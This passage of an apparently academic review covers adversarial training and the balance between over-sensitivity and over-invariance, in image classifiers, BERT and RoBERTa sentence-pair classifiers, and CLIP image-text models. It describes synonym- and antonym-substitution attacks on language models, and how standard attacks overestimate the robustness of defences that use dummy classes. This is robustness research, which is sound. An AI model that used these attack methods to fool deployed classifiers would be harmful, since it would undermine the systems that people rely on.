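| Training at up to 16/255 | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, gradient attack at 16/255 | CIFAR-10, Square at 16/255 | CIFAR-100, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, neither term | 71.64% | 25.91% | 31.75% | 50.99% |
| Growing radius, neither term | 77.16% | 24.93% | 32.01% | 57.77% |
| Growing radius, mixed target only | 78.47% | 24.05% | 31.37% | 58.47% |
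| Growing radius, perceptual term only | 79.29% | 23.65% | 31.23% | 58.84% |
| Full method | 80.24% | 22.73% | 31.16% | 60.27% |

The full method is 8.6 points more accurate on unmodified CIFAR-10 images than training at a fixed radius. The growing radius accounts for 5.5 of those points, and the two terms that deal with label changes account for 3.1. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gains are 6.8 and 2.5 points. About two thirds or more of the recovered accuracy therefore came from growing the radius, which does not exempt label-changing perturbations.

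Other evidence points to the schedule. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) found that PGD training on CIFAR-10 at a fixed radius of 24/255 failed almost completely, with 10.90% accuracy on unmodified images. When they instead raised the radius from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs, that accuracy was 58.36%.

### What stands in for the oracle

The mixed target uses the network's own output in place of a human label, which works worst when the network is already too invariant. Suppose a strongly perturbed frog looks like a deer to people, but the network still gives it an 85% probability of frog. The target becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.85, or 0.89, almost the same as the 0.9 used without mixing, so the perturbation gets almost no exemption even though it changed the label people would give.

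The attack is also unlikely to find such cases, because it maximises the classification loss and so searches for images that change the network's output. The opposite mistake can also occur. If an attack fools the network while the picture still shows a frog, the network may again give frog a 20% probability, and the target falls to 0.76, just as it would for a real deer. This trains the network to be less certain about a harmless change.

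The perceptual term has a related problem, because choosing a useful value of λ requires someone to judge when the label has changed. Addepalli and colleagues made that judgement by looking at examples. They prove that some value of λ makes the attack preserve the label, but their proof lets λ grow without limit, which pushes the perturbation towards no perceptual change. They also observe that a very large λ weakens the attack.

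The evaluation doesn't settle whether the exemption worked. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of labelling perturbed images and test only part of their original goals: accuracy on unmodified images, robustness at 8/255, and robustness to label-preserving attacks at 16/255. They don't measure how often the network follows a label that has changed. In the ablations, adding the two oracle-related terms lowered accuracy under the gradient attack at 16/255 from 24.93% to 22.73%. The score compares every output with the original label, so this fall could be a loss of robustness or could partly reflect correct responses to images in which people now see another class. Accuracy under Square, which should mostly preserve the label, also fell, from 32.01% to 31.16%, so at least some of the change is probably a loss of robustness.

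Perturbations of a given size change the appearance of low-contrast images more easily than high-contrast ones. When Addepalli and colleagues grouped test images by contrast, their method's advantage over AWP grew with contrast. This is indirect evidence that the network became more robust mainly where perturbations don't change the label. But contrast is only a proxy for a label change, and a smaller advantage on low-contrast images doesn't show that the network predicted the new label when the label changed.

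### Why no simple distance can mark the boundary

A better perceptual distance might seem to solve these problems, since training could then demand the old label only within a perceptual radius. Tramèr and colleagues prove a lemma that limits this hope. They call a distance aligned with the oracle O if, for every input x:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

The distance must place every input with the same label as x closer to x than any input with a different label. By the lemma, building such a distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

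The proof works in both directions. With an aligned distance, a classifier can store one correctly labelled example of each class and give any new input the label of the closest one. A new photograph of a frog is closer to the stored frog than to any other stored example, so the label is always right. Ten stored photographs would be enough to classify CIFAR-10 perfectly. Conversely, a perfect classifier defines an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise. But anyone who could compute this distance would already have the classifier that training was meant to produce.

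When a distance is not aligned, a single radius can be too large for some perturbations and too small for others. Suppose that redrawing an 8 as a 3 changes 25 pixels, while moving the same 8 sideways changes 100. With a radius of 25 or more, training includes the redrawn 3 and labels it an 8. With a smaller radius, training leaves out the moved 8, so the network may misclassify it. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument against l_p norms, but it applies equally to LPIPS. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training computes LPIPS with a network that misclassifies about a fifth of unmodified CIFAR-10 images, so there is little reason to expect that distance to be aligned.

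The lemma concerns perfect alignment, which requires every frog to be closer to every other frog than to any deer, however different the two frogs look. Adversarial training requires much less, because it compares each image only with its own perturbed versions. An imperfect distance can therefore still reduce errors, as the gain from the perceptual term suggests. The lemma rules out only a distance that removes the need to learn the task.

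### A separate radius for each example

Another way to relax the demand is to keep the norm but give each training example its own radius, as Ding and colleagues do in Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training. An example's margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. For each correctly classified example, the method runs an attack, searches along the attack's direction for the point where the predicted class changes, and trains on that point with the original label. It stops enlarging an example's margin once the margin reaches a set maximum, and it trains on misclassified examples without perturbing them.

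With the maximum set to 32/255 on CIFAR-10, the network kept 84.36% accuracy on unmodified images. Its accuracy was 47.18% under attacks of 8/255 and 18.91% under attacks of 16/255, compared with 46.47% and 12.33% for PGD training at a fixed 8/255. Setting an impossibly large radius therefore did much less harm than it does in ordinary adversarial training. However, the margin is measured to the network's own decision boundary, not to the point where people would change their answer. If the network is too invariant around an image, the margin is already too large, and it shrinks only if other training examples push the boundary back.

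Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, adjust the radius by trial. After a warm-up period at a fixed radius, the method attacks each image at slightly more than its current radius. If the network resists, the radius grows. If the network fails there but resists at the current radius, the radius stays the same, and if it fails at both, the radius shrinks. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on unmodified images from 83.20% to 87.26%, while accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. The exchange was larger on ImageNet, where the comparison network trained at a fixed 16/255 and the attacks aimed for a randomly chosen class:

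| ImageNet training | Unmodified | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Radius per image | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

The chosen radii seem to follow human perception to some extent. Many images with small radii were ambiguous, and perturbations of 16/255 made them look like another class, while images with large radii kept their appearance. Balaji and colleagues judged this from sample images and did not ask people to label them.

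A smaller radius exempts every perturbation beyond it, including harmless ones, because a ball has the same size in all directions. It may also fail to prevent invariance errors outside the ball. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that a network trained at radius 0.2 already did worse than an undefended network on label-changing edits of 0.3 and 0.4. Yet its robustness to ordinary attacks hardly extended beyond the training radius, with only 6% accuracy at 0.3.

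In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation of 0.8/255 could change the output. Training on smaller perturbations of these images barely affected robustness and could improve accuracy on unmodified images, whereas shrinking the perturbations of other images greatly reduced robustness. Their method therefore uses a smaller, fixed radius for images near the boundary. It also attacks two altered copies of each image, blends the results, and trains the model so that its output on the blend matches the blend of its outputs on the copies before the attack.

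The aim is to let the network's internal activations change with the input as long as the final label stays the same. This may preserve information that ordinary adversarial training discards, but the method doesn't train the network to change its label when people would change theirs.

### Helper examples and dummy classes

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) use additional "helper" examples to reduce the excessive margin that adversarial training creates. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, describe this method as adapting the perturbations to make the decision boundary smoother. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, also use helper examples, which they get with little extra computation while generating the attacks. They report higher accuracy on unmodified images without losing robustness.

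Wang, Liu and colleagues add a dummy class for each real one, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. They had found that up to 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images were misclassified under every adversarial training method they tried, and concluded that forcing original and attacked images into the same class was too strict. In their method, an ordinary frog image might have a target of 0.8 for "frog" and 0.2 for "dummy frog", and an attacked one the reverse. At test time, the system converts "dummy frog" back to "frog". Without split targets, when ordinary images belonged only to real classes and attacked images only to dummy ones, accuracy was high against the attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack.

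The table brings together published results for small networks on CIFAR-10. Training details differ between papers, so small gaps mean little.

| Method | Unmodified images | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| MMA | 85.50% | 37.20% |
| Helper examples | 84.90% | 49.08% |
| Oracle-aligned | 80.24% | 50.88% |
| Smaller radius near the boundary, with blending | 83.69% | 47.94% |
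| PGD training with dummy classes | 88.81% | 58.61% |

The result for dummy classes is far better than the rest but probably too high. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains why standard attacks severely overestimate the robustness of such defences. These attacks try to make any class score higher than the correct one. For a frog, the easiest such class is "dummy frog", so the attack moves the output there, which counts as a success. But the system then converts "dummy frog" back to "frog", so its final answer is still correct. A proper test must push the output away from both "frog" and "dummy frog" at once.

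Dummy classes also leave the central conflict unresolved. "Frog" and "dummy frog" both count as "frog" in the final answer, so the model is still trained to answer "frog" throughout the perturbation ball, even for a perturbed frog that people now see as a deer.

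## Balanced adversarial training on sentence pairs

Adversarial training on images relies on guesses about which perturbations change the true label. In text, swapping a word for its antonym often changes the label, so a program can generate both harmless and label-changing edits for training. Chen and colleagues use both in a method they call balanced adversarial training. It aims to reduce both sensitivity errors, which they call fickle, and invariance errors, which they call obstinate.

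### The synonym and antonym attacks

Chen and colleagues chose sentence-pair tasks because reversing the meaning of one word in one sentence usually breaks the relation between the two sentences. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference. QQP, which contains questions from Quora, and MRPC test whether a classifier can tell if two texts mean the same thing. The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa.

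The synonym attack looks for fickle errors. It ranks the words of an input by their influence on the output, then replaces as many as needed, in that order, until the output changes or no words are left. Each replacement must have the same part of speech as the original word and be close to it in GloVe, a table of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts are near each other.

The antonym attack searches for obstinate errors by replacing only one word with an antonym from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. The attack succeeds if the output stays the same. Chen and colleagues left out MNLI pairs labelled neutral and QQP pairs labelled non-duplicate, because an antonym is unlikely to change those labels.

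In one MNLI example, the premise is that employers are still driving, and the hypothesis is that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. BERT predicts "entailment" with 99.3% probability. The synonym attack changes "employers" to "employer" in the premise and "continued" to "incessant" in the hypothesis, and BERT then predicts "neutral" with 94.7% probability. The antonym attack instead changes "employers" to "employee" in the hypothesis, and BERT still predicts "entailment" with 99.5% probability, although the premise contains no information about employees. Both attacks damage the grammar.

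### How training on synonyms raised antonym errors

To test the effects of one-sided training, Chen and colleagues used the method from *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020). At each training step, SAFER replaces the words of a sentence with randomly chosen near-synonyms and keeps the original label, without checking whether the network misclassifies the altered sentence.

SAFER can also prove that a classifier resists synonym attacks. At test time, the network classifies many copies of a sentence with randomly replaced words, and the most common class is the output. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, its random replacements come from a different list that mostly overlaps with the original. Suppose the attacker swaps all ten words of a sentence and each pair of lists shares 99% of its words. The share of copies in any class can then change by at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percentage points.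 If the leading class is more than 19.2 points ahead of the next, no combination of synonyms can change the output.

An ordinary BERT classifier labeled 91% of unmodified film reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under a synonym attack. Ye and colleagues used SAFER to prove that BERT would label 87.35% of reviews correctly no matter which listed synonyms an attacker substituted. As with the certified MNIST network, the proof assumes that none of these substitutions changes the true label.

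That assumption can fail. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind", which changes meaning when "race" becomes "competition". Training on such a swap with the original label teaches the network to ignore a change in meaning. In the original SAFER method, a word and its replacement may be connected only through a chain of near-synonyms, so their meanings can differ more. When Ye and colleagues raised the number of allowed replacements per word from 100 to 1,000, the accuracy of a small network on unmodified reviews fell from 88.1% to 67.5%.

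On MNLI, SAFER lowered the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36.6% to 10.6%, but raised that of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 63.3%. For RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 30.9% to 10.0% and the antonym rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. BERT's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the increase in successful antonym attacks. Smaller training batches made both changes larger, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the synonym examples.

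Antonym success rose by 2 to 11 points in all six combinations of model and dataset tested. Some of this increase could come from longer training, since SAFER ran for 15 epochs and the comparison with ordinary training is a single baseline figure.

Other adversarial training on text does not always have this trade-off. Chen and colleagues also tested A2T, which trains on synonym swaps found by attacking the network. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced the method. On QQP, A2T lowered both rates for BERT, from 21.2% to 14.7% for synonyms and from 44.9% to 36.3% for antonyms. In the other three comparisons, the antonym rate changed by less than two points. The evidence for a trade-off is much stronger for SAFER than for adversarial training on text in general.

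In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) found a smaller trade-off with a third method, FreeLB, which perturbs word vectors instead of swapping words. Their test is stronger in one respect, because people made the label-changing edits. For BERT on film reviews, FreeLB raised accuracy under a synonym attack from 88.7% to 91.9% and lowered accuracy on the edited reviews from 89.8% to 87.7%. On SNLI, accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 56.1% and accuracy on the edited texts fell from 73.0% to 71.4%. RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited texts fell by less than one point on each dataset.

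Only the FreeLB version misclassified one review, whose writer fondly recalls the Muppets, then complains that the film is dizzying and advises knowledgeable adults against it. Wang, Ding and colleagues suggest that the network treated the few negative passages as noise.

### The pairwise and triplet losses

Balanced adversarial training generates two altered versions of each training input x. One, x_f, has random synonym swaps, and the other, x_o, has an antonym swap. The loss pulls the network's internal representation of x_f towards that of x and pushes the representation of x_o away. Like SAFER, the method does not check whether either version fools the network, which saves computation.

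Let d be the distance between two representations. The pairwise version of the loss is:

−log p(y | x) + α · d(x, x_f) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_o))

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the unmodified input. The second grows as the synonym version moves away from the original. The third penalises an antonym version that lies within the margin m of the original, and is zero otherwise. The weights α and β scale the second and third terms, respectively.

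The triplet version compares the two distances directly:

−log p(y | x) + λ · max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

Here the extra term is zero only when the antonym version is at least m farther from the original than the synonym version is. If the program finds no synonym or no antonym for an input, it drops the corresponding part of either loss.

Chen and colleagues describe d as cosine similarity, but the losses work as intended only if d is a distance, such as one minus that similarity. They say d ranges from 0 to 1 and set the margin to 1.

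Suppose the synonym version lies at a distance of 0.2 and the antonym version at 0.3. With a margin of 0.3, the triplet term is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.3, or 0.2, and it disappears once the antonym version reaches 0.5. With a margin of 1, the term is:

0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.9

If training moves the distances to 0.1 and 0.8, the term is still 0.3. It reaches zero only when the synonym version has the same representation as the original and the antonym version is at the maximum distance of 1. Until then, the term pushes on the distances equally strongly, however far apart the inputs already are.

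At this margin, the two losses are also nearly the same. Neither "max" has any effect while both distances lie between 0 and 1, so the added terms become:

pairwise: α · d(x, x_f) + β · (1 − d(x, x_o))

triplet: λ · [ d(x, x_f) + 1 − d(x, x_o) ]

If α, β and λ are equal, the losses are identical. Chen and colleagues conclude that the triplet version works better against antonyms, but the difference probably comes from the choice of weights. (Cosine distance can exceed 1 when two representations point in opposing directions, in which case the losses would differ.)

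Neither loss uses the new label of the antonym version. When "employers" becomes "employee", the correct label must no longer be "entailment", but it doesn't matter whether it is now "neutral" or "contradiction". This avoids the main burden of training on counterfactual edits, where someone has to supply or check the new label.

The idea goes back to Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. They altered messages to a technical-support chatbot by adding a negation or swapping in an antonym, for example turning advice to install Ubuntu into advice to uninstall it. Nobody had written the right reply to the altered message, so they penalised the chatbot when the old reply remained too probable:

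max(0, M + log P(old reply | altered message) − log P(old reply | original message))

They scored the chatbot by how well the technical verbs in its replies matched those in the old replies. The score was 5.94 out of 100 on the original messages and 6.06 after negation, so the chatbot effectively ignored the word "not". After training with this loss, the score on negated messages fell to 5.01, as intended, while the score on original messages barely changed, at 6.07. The score on messages altered with antonyms fell from 5.85 to 5.43. The measure is crude, since even replies to the original messages matched poorly.

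Niu and Bansal penalised the output itself. Balanced adversarial training instead acts on the representation before the last layer, so that layer can still give two inputs the same label even when their representations are well separated.

### Results on four datasets

The table shows attack success rates after ordinary training, SAFER and the triplet version of balanced training. Lower is better.

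| Dataset and model | Antonym attack: ordinary | Antonym attack: SAFER | Antonym attack: balanced | Synonym attack: ordinary | Synonym attack: SAFER | Synonym attack: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 57.5% | 63.3% | 34.3% | 36.6% | 10.6% | 25.7% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 55.9% | 67.2% | 33.0% | 30.9% | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| QQP, BERT | 44.9% | 50.1% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 4.8% | 15.7% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 40.5% | 46.1% | 13.0% | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.9% |
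| MRPC, BERT | 67.8% | 77.2% | 45.2% | 8.2% | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| SNLI, BERT | 69.9% | 72.1% | 44.2% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 15.5% |

Compared with ordinary training, balanced training lowered the success rate of antonym attacks by 23 to 29 points and that of synonym attacks by 2 to 12 points. Accuracy on unmodified pairs stayed within 0.7 points of ordinary training in every row. For BERT on MNLI, it rose from 84.0% to 84.7%.

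Balanced training protects less against synonym attacks than SAFER does, reducing their success rate by only a seventh to a half as much. For RoBERTa on MNLI, SAFER lowered the rate by 20.9 points and balanced training by 3.3. A2T also did better than balanced training against synonym attacks in all four comparisons on MNLI and QQP. Someone mainly concerned about these attacks would therefore choose a different method.

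The weights shift the balance between the two errors. When Chen and colleagues raised α, which pulls synonym versions closer, antonym attacks succeeded more often. When they raised β, synonym attacks succeeded slightly more often. A larger λ in the triplet loss lowered ordinary accuracy. Both attack success rates fell as the margin approached 1, so the constant push seems to help even though it does not depend on how far the edited text has already moved.

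Batch size mattered much less than it did for SAFER. For BERT on MNLI, antonym success was 34.6%, 31.1% and 32.2% with batches of 8, 16 and 32, and synonym success stayed close to 26%. The gains carried over to MNLI's second validation set, which uses kinds of text absent from the training data. There, antonym success for BERT fell from 58.6% to 34.6% and synonym success from 41.2% to 29.0%.

### What the attack rates can hide

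The training and the attacks use the same kinds of substitution, so a network could learn that an antonym in one sentence of a pair means the pair no longer matches, without becoming better at detecting a changed date or a reversed order of events. Joshi and He's experiments on narrow edits suggest this is a serious possibility. The second MNLI validation set doesn't rule it out, because it applies the same kinds of edits to new text.

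A general increase in sensitivity to wording can't explain the results, because the networks also changed their outputs less often under synonym attacks. But the networks could have learned to react to antonyms regardless of what the whole sentence means. Combining an antonym with a negation would test this, because the meaning stays the same when "the shop is open" becomes "the shop is not closed". A network that has only learned to react to antonyms would wrongly treat the two sentences as different. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) uses a test set of this kind, called SemAntoNeg. Chen and colleagues did not run such a test.

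Clumsy edits give the classifier another shortcut. Phrases like "employee have continued" could reveal that a program altered the sentence, although synonym swaps can be just as awkward.

Replacing a word with its antonym also leaves some labels unchanged. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) swapped nouns and adjectives in MNLI sentences for WordNet antonyms and paired each edited sentence with its original. For 86 of 100 sampled pairs, at least two of three annotators judged that the sentences contradicted each other. The swap may not produce a contradiction if the program picks the wrong sense of a word, or if the word hardly matters, such as a conversational "yes" at the end of a sentence that becomes "no".

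This affects how to interpret the lowest attack rates. If 14% of the antonym swaps in QQP also leave the label unchanged, even a perfect classifier would have a measured rate of 14%, because it would rightly keep its output on those pairs. That is slightly higher than RoBERTa's 13.0% after balanced training. Below some unknown level, a lower rate could mean that the network is changing correct answers. The real share for QQP may differ, because comparing a sentence with an edited copy of itself is easier than comparing two separately written questions.

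Training has the same problem, because the loss pushes the original and swapped versions apart even when the swap leaves the label unchanged. With a margin of 1, it pushes them as far apart as two versions with opposite meanings.

On MNLI and SNLI, a network can resist an attack and still answer incorrectly, because there are three labels and any change of output counts as resistance. If the right answer after the swap is "neutral" and the network outputs "contradiction", it has avoided an invariance error but is still wrong. QQP has only two labels, so a changed output is right whenever the swap changes the correct label. New human labels for the edited pairs would show both whether the swap changed the correct label and whether the network's output is right.

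A further experiment limits how widely the findings apply. Chen and colleagues created obstinate examples for toxicity detection by adding or removing toxic words in online comments. Adding toxic words succeeded almost 100% of the time, so they saw no trade-off to study and left the task out. This failure is more severe than any in the table, and they do not report whether balanced training would have reduced it.

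They also tried a negation attack, which changes "I can do it" to "I can't do it" or removes a negation. SAFER raised the attack's success rate on QQP but caused no significant trade-off on MNLI. Robustness to synonyms therefore doesn't reduce sensitivity to every kind of meaningful change. They tested negation only on SAFER, although it would have been a convenient way to test balanced training on a type of edit not used in that training.

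### Other kinds of edit and newer language models

*CLINE*, which preceded balanced training by a year, offers a better view of transfer to unfamiliar edits. Wang, Ding and colleagues continued RoBERTa's pretraining on books and Wikipedia, making two altered copies of each text. One had about 40% of its words replaced, mostly with synonyms and related words. The other had about 20% replaced with antonyms and random words. The added contrastive loss was:

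−log [ exp(h · h_syn) / (exp(h · h_syn) + exp(h · h_ant)) ]

Here h is the representation of the original, h_syn that of the synonym copy, and h_ant that of the antonym copy. The loss falls as the original becomes more similar to the synonym copy than to the antonym copy. Another loss term trained the network to detect which words had been replaced. Wang, Ding and colleagues then trained the model on each task in the usual way and tested it on edits made by people.

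| Dataset | Original texts, RoBERTa → CLINE | Human-edited texts, RoBERTa → CLINE | Both versions right, RoBERTa → CLINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 93.6% → 94.5% | 93.0% → 93.9% | 87.1% → 88.5% |
| Perspectrum, views for or against a claim | 80.6% → 81.6% | 78.8% → 80.2% | 65.0% → 72.2% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 69.6% → 73.9% | 60.6% → 63.9% | 43.9% → 47.8% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 90.8% → 91.3% | 75.2% → 76.0% | 67.8% → 69.2% |

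On average, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the edited texts and 1.7 points on the original texts. The model improved generally, with little sign of an extra gain on changed meanings, except perhaps on Perspectrum, where it got both versions right much more often. The extra pretraining may account for some of the improvement. Wang, Ding and colleagues also chose the learning rate that gave the best results on the edited test sets, which tends to raise scores on those sets. The gains are small compared with the drop of more than 20 points in antonym success under balanced training, though the measures and methods differ.

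*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) applies a similar idea to negation, which occurs in about a quarter of English sentences. The network learns to predict whether one sentence coherently follows another, and the incoherent examples come from adding or removing a negation in the second sentence. The paper mainly targets smaller models, which are cheaper to run.

Nobody appears to have published a test of balanced adversarial training on today's large language models, but suitable datasets now exist. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) provides 105,048 pairs of questions with and without negation, filtered from 126,756 to remove pairs that were ungrammatical or ambiguous or that negated the wrong part of the question. Another dataset, ScoNe-NLI, isolates the effect of which words a negation applies to. It has six groups of sentence pairs, each with 1,002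 training and 200 test examples, according to *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026). Training a network on synonym and antonym substitutions and testing it on these datasets would show whether it had learned more than those substitutions.

Increasing model size has not reliably prevented obstinate errors. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which larger models were sometimes less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and only training on instructions eased the problem.

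In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested six leading models of mid-2025 on 50 programming problems. They replaced key words with their opposites, such as "max" with "min", and ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problem. They counted a program as adapting to the change if it failed these tests, since a program that passed had solved the old task. When the original function name stayed in place, only 54% of the programs adapted. This figure is probably too high, because the models also failed 8–15% of the unaltered problems. Versions with extended reasoning did not adapt significantly more often.

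The function name may have misled the models, since it still described the old task. With a neutral name, the median share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. These rates are also not comparable with those for BERT, because the task is code generation, which has no fixed list of classes.

*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) is closer to the sentence-pair tasks. It tests whether automatic measures detect when one word reverses the force of a law, using 373 edits of Quebec statutes in French, such as replacing "must" with "may". A DeepSeek language model rated how well the second sentence in each pair preserved the meaning of the first. It gave identical sentences 10 out of 10, edited ones 6.69, and unrelated ones 1.06.

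Much of that leniency came from the instruction to deduct one point per error. With a simpler prompt, the edit lowered the score by 69% of the gap between the scores for identical and unrelated sentences, compared with 42% with the detailed prompt. Seven measures based on ordinary text representations changed by only 2% to 4% of that gap, which illustrates why balanced training explicitly pushes representations apart.

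A classifier trained for natural language inference moved by 67%, the most of any measure under the standard set-up. Baral cautions that the classifier's training data contain many similar contrasts, so it may be reacting to a familiar kind of edit rather than to the change in the law. A test with rewordings that preserve the meaning would help distinguish the two explanations, but LexFlip does not yet include one.

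## Paired training examples in image–text and reward models

Balanced adversarial training pairs an edit that should change the model's output with one that should not. Researchers have since applied the same pairing to two kinds of model that give scores instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Image–text models score how well a caption fits an image. Reward models score how well an answer responds to a question, and developers use these scores to train chatbots.

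Image–text models and reward models both act as classifiers of pairs when two of their scores are compared. A true caption should score higher than a false one for the same image, and a good answer should score higher than a bad one to the same question. An invariance error occurs when an edit makes a caption false but the edited caption still scores at least as high as the true one. A sensitivity error occurs when a true caption is reworded without changing its meaning and then scores lower than a false one. Likewise, a factual mistake should lower an answer's reward, while bullet points or extra length should not raise it.

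### Captions with their words in the wrong places

CLIP, the best-known image–text model, has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether image–text models are sensitive to word order. In the relations test, a model had to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the attributes test, the choice was between captions such as one describing a crouched cat and an open door and one describing an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP was right 59% of the time on relations and 62% on attributes, where guessing would give 50%. BLIP, another image–text model, gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of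 81%.

CLIP's training does little to teach it word order. The model must match each image in a batch with its own caption. The other captions usually describe quite different scenes, so knowing which words occur is enough. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in the captions of 5,000 test images, BLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 69.0% of the images, down from 81.4%. CLIP fell from 50.3% to 34.1%, a larger drop than the "marginal" loss they describe for most models, but its score was still far above chance.

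The two networks may still hold information about word order that the image–text score does not use. As its title indicates, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the failure to how images are matched with text, not to how either is represented on its own.

### Hard negatives in the contrastive loss

A hard negative is a caption edited slightly to make it false. Yuksekgonul and colleagues added hard negatives to CLIP's training and called the resulting model NegCLIP. They generated the negatives with a program that swapped two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases in each caption. They also put similar images in the same batch, which made the ordinary captions harder to tell apart too.

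*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) writes out the loss. For image i in a batch, it amounts to:

loss = −log [ exp(k·s(i, cᵢ)) / ( Σⱼ exp(k·s(i, cⱼ)) + Σⱼ exp(k·s(i, c̃ⱼ)) ) ]

Here, s is the cosine similarity, cⱼ are the true captions in the batch, c̃ⱼ are their edited versions, and k is a scale factor. Without the second sum, the formula is CLIP's ordinary loss. CLIP also has a loss for matching each caption to its image, which stays the same because a false caption has no matching image.

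In an example from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a caption describes a horse eating grass while a zebra drinks water. Swapping the animals makes the caption false but keeps every word. Suppose the true caption has a similarity of 0.30 to the image, the swapped one 0.29 and an unrelated one 0.10, and that the scaling factor k is 100. The ordinary loss compares only 0.30 with 0.10 and is about two billionths, so this example would barely change the model. With the swapped caption included, the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. It falls to 0.007 if training lowers the swapped caption's similarity to 0.25.

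Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared NegCLIP with the original CLIP and with a version that they trained further on the same images, from the COCO dataset, without hard negatives:

| Test | CLIP | Further training only | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations (guessing: 50%) | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes (guessing: 50%) | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO captions (guessing: 20%) | 46% | 36% | 86% |
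| ImageNet classification | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Finding the caption for a COCO image | 50% | 59% | 56% |

Further training alone worsened results on word order, so the whole gain there came from the hard negatives and similar images. They lowered scores on the last two tests by two or three points.

The 81% for relations overstates NegCLIP's accuracy across test cases because it gives every relation equal weight. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up 15,482 of the 23,937 cases, and NegCLIP was right on only 50% of those. Counting each case equally, its accuracy was at most about 63%, even if it got every verb right. On "behind", accuracy fell from 56% to 29%, well below chance. Further training alone also lowered accuracy on "behind", to 34%, so both networks may have learned which object captions usually name first instead of where the objects are.

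### True captions that hard negatives teach a model to reject

Every edited caption in NegCLIP's training is false, so a network can lower its loss by detecting edits, without checking captions against images. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with hard positives, which are small edits that keep a caption true. For "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative replaces "next to" with "far from", and the hard positive replaces it with "near". Other hard positives change "white" to "ivory" and "brown" to "chestnut".

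The next table shows results for replaced words. A model passes the usual test if it scores the original caption higher than the false one. It passes the stricter test if it scores both the original and the reworded caption higher than the false one.

| Model | Original beats false caption | Original and rewording both beat it | Only the original beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 14.9% |
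| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 16.6% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 38.7% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 18.2% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 11.0% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |

DAC-LLM, which trains on hard negatives and on several captions written by a language model, shows the trade-off most clearly. It scored the false caption above the original less often than CLIP did, by 26 percentage points, but the share of cases where it rejected only the rewording rose by 24 points. Its average scores were 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for false ones and 0.131 for rewordings, so it penalised rewordings slightly more than false captions.

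The other models support only a weaker conclusion. When the original caption beat the false one, the rewording still lost to the false one 24% of the time for CLIP, 24% for NegCLIP and 25% for Kamath and colleagues' own network trained with hard negatives only. The latter two detected more false captions than CLIP, with almost no change in how often they rejected rewordings. For DAC-LLM the rate was 44%. Kamath and colleagues also state that inconsistency between the two true captions rose in almost all cases after training on hard negatives, but their figures show a rise in 10 of 14 comparisons. Training on hard negatives alone can therefore make a model better at detecting false captions but more likely to reject true rewordings, to a degree that depends on the training method.

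### What adding rewordings recovered

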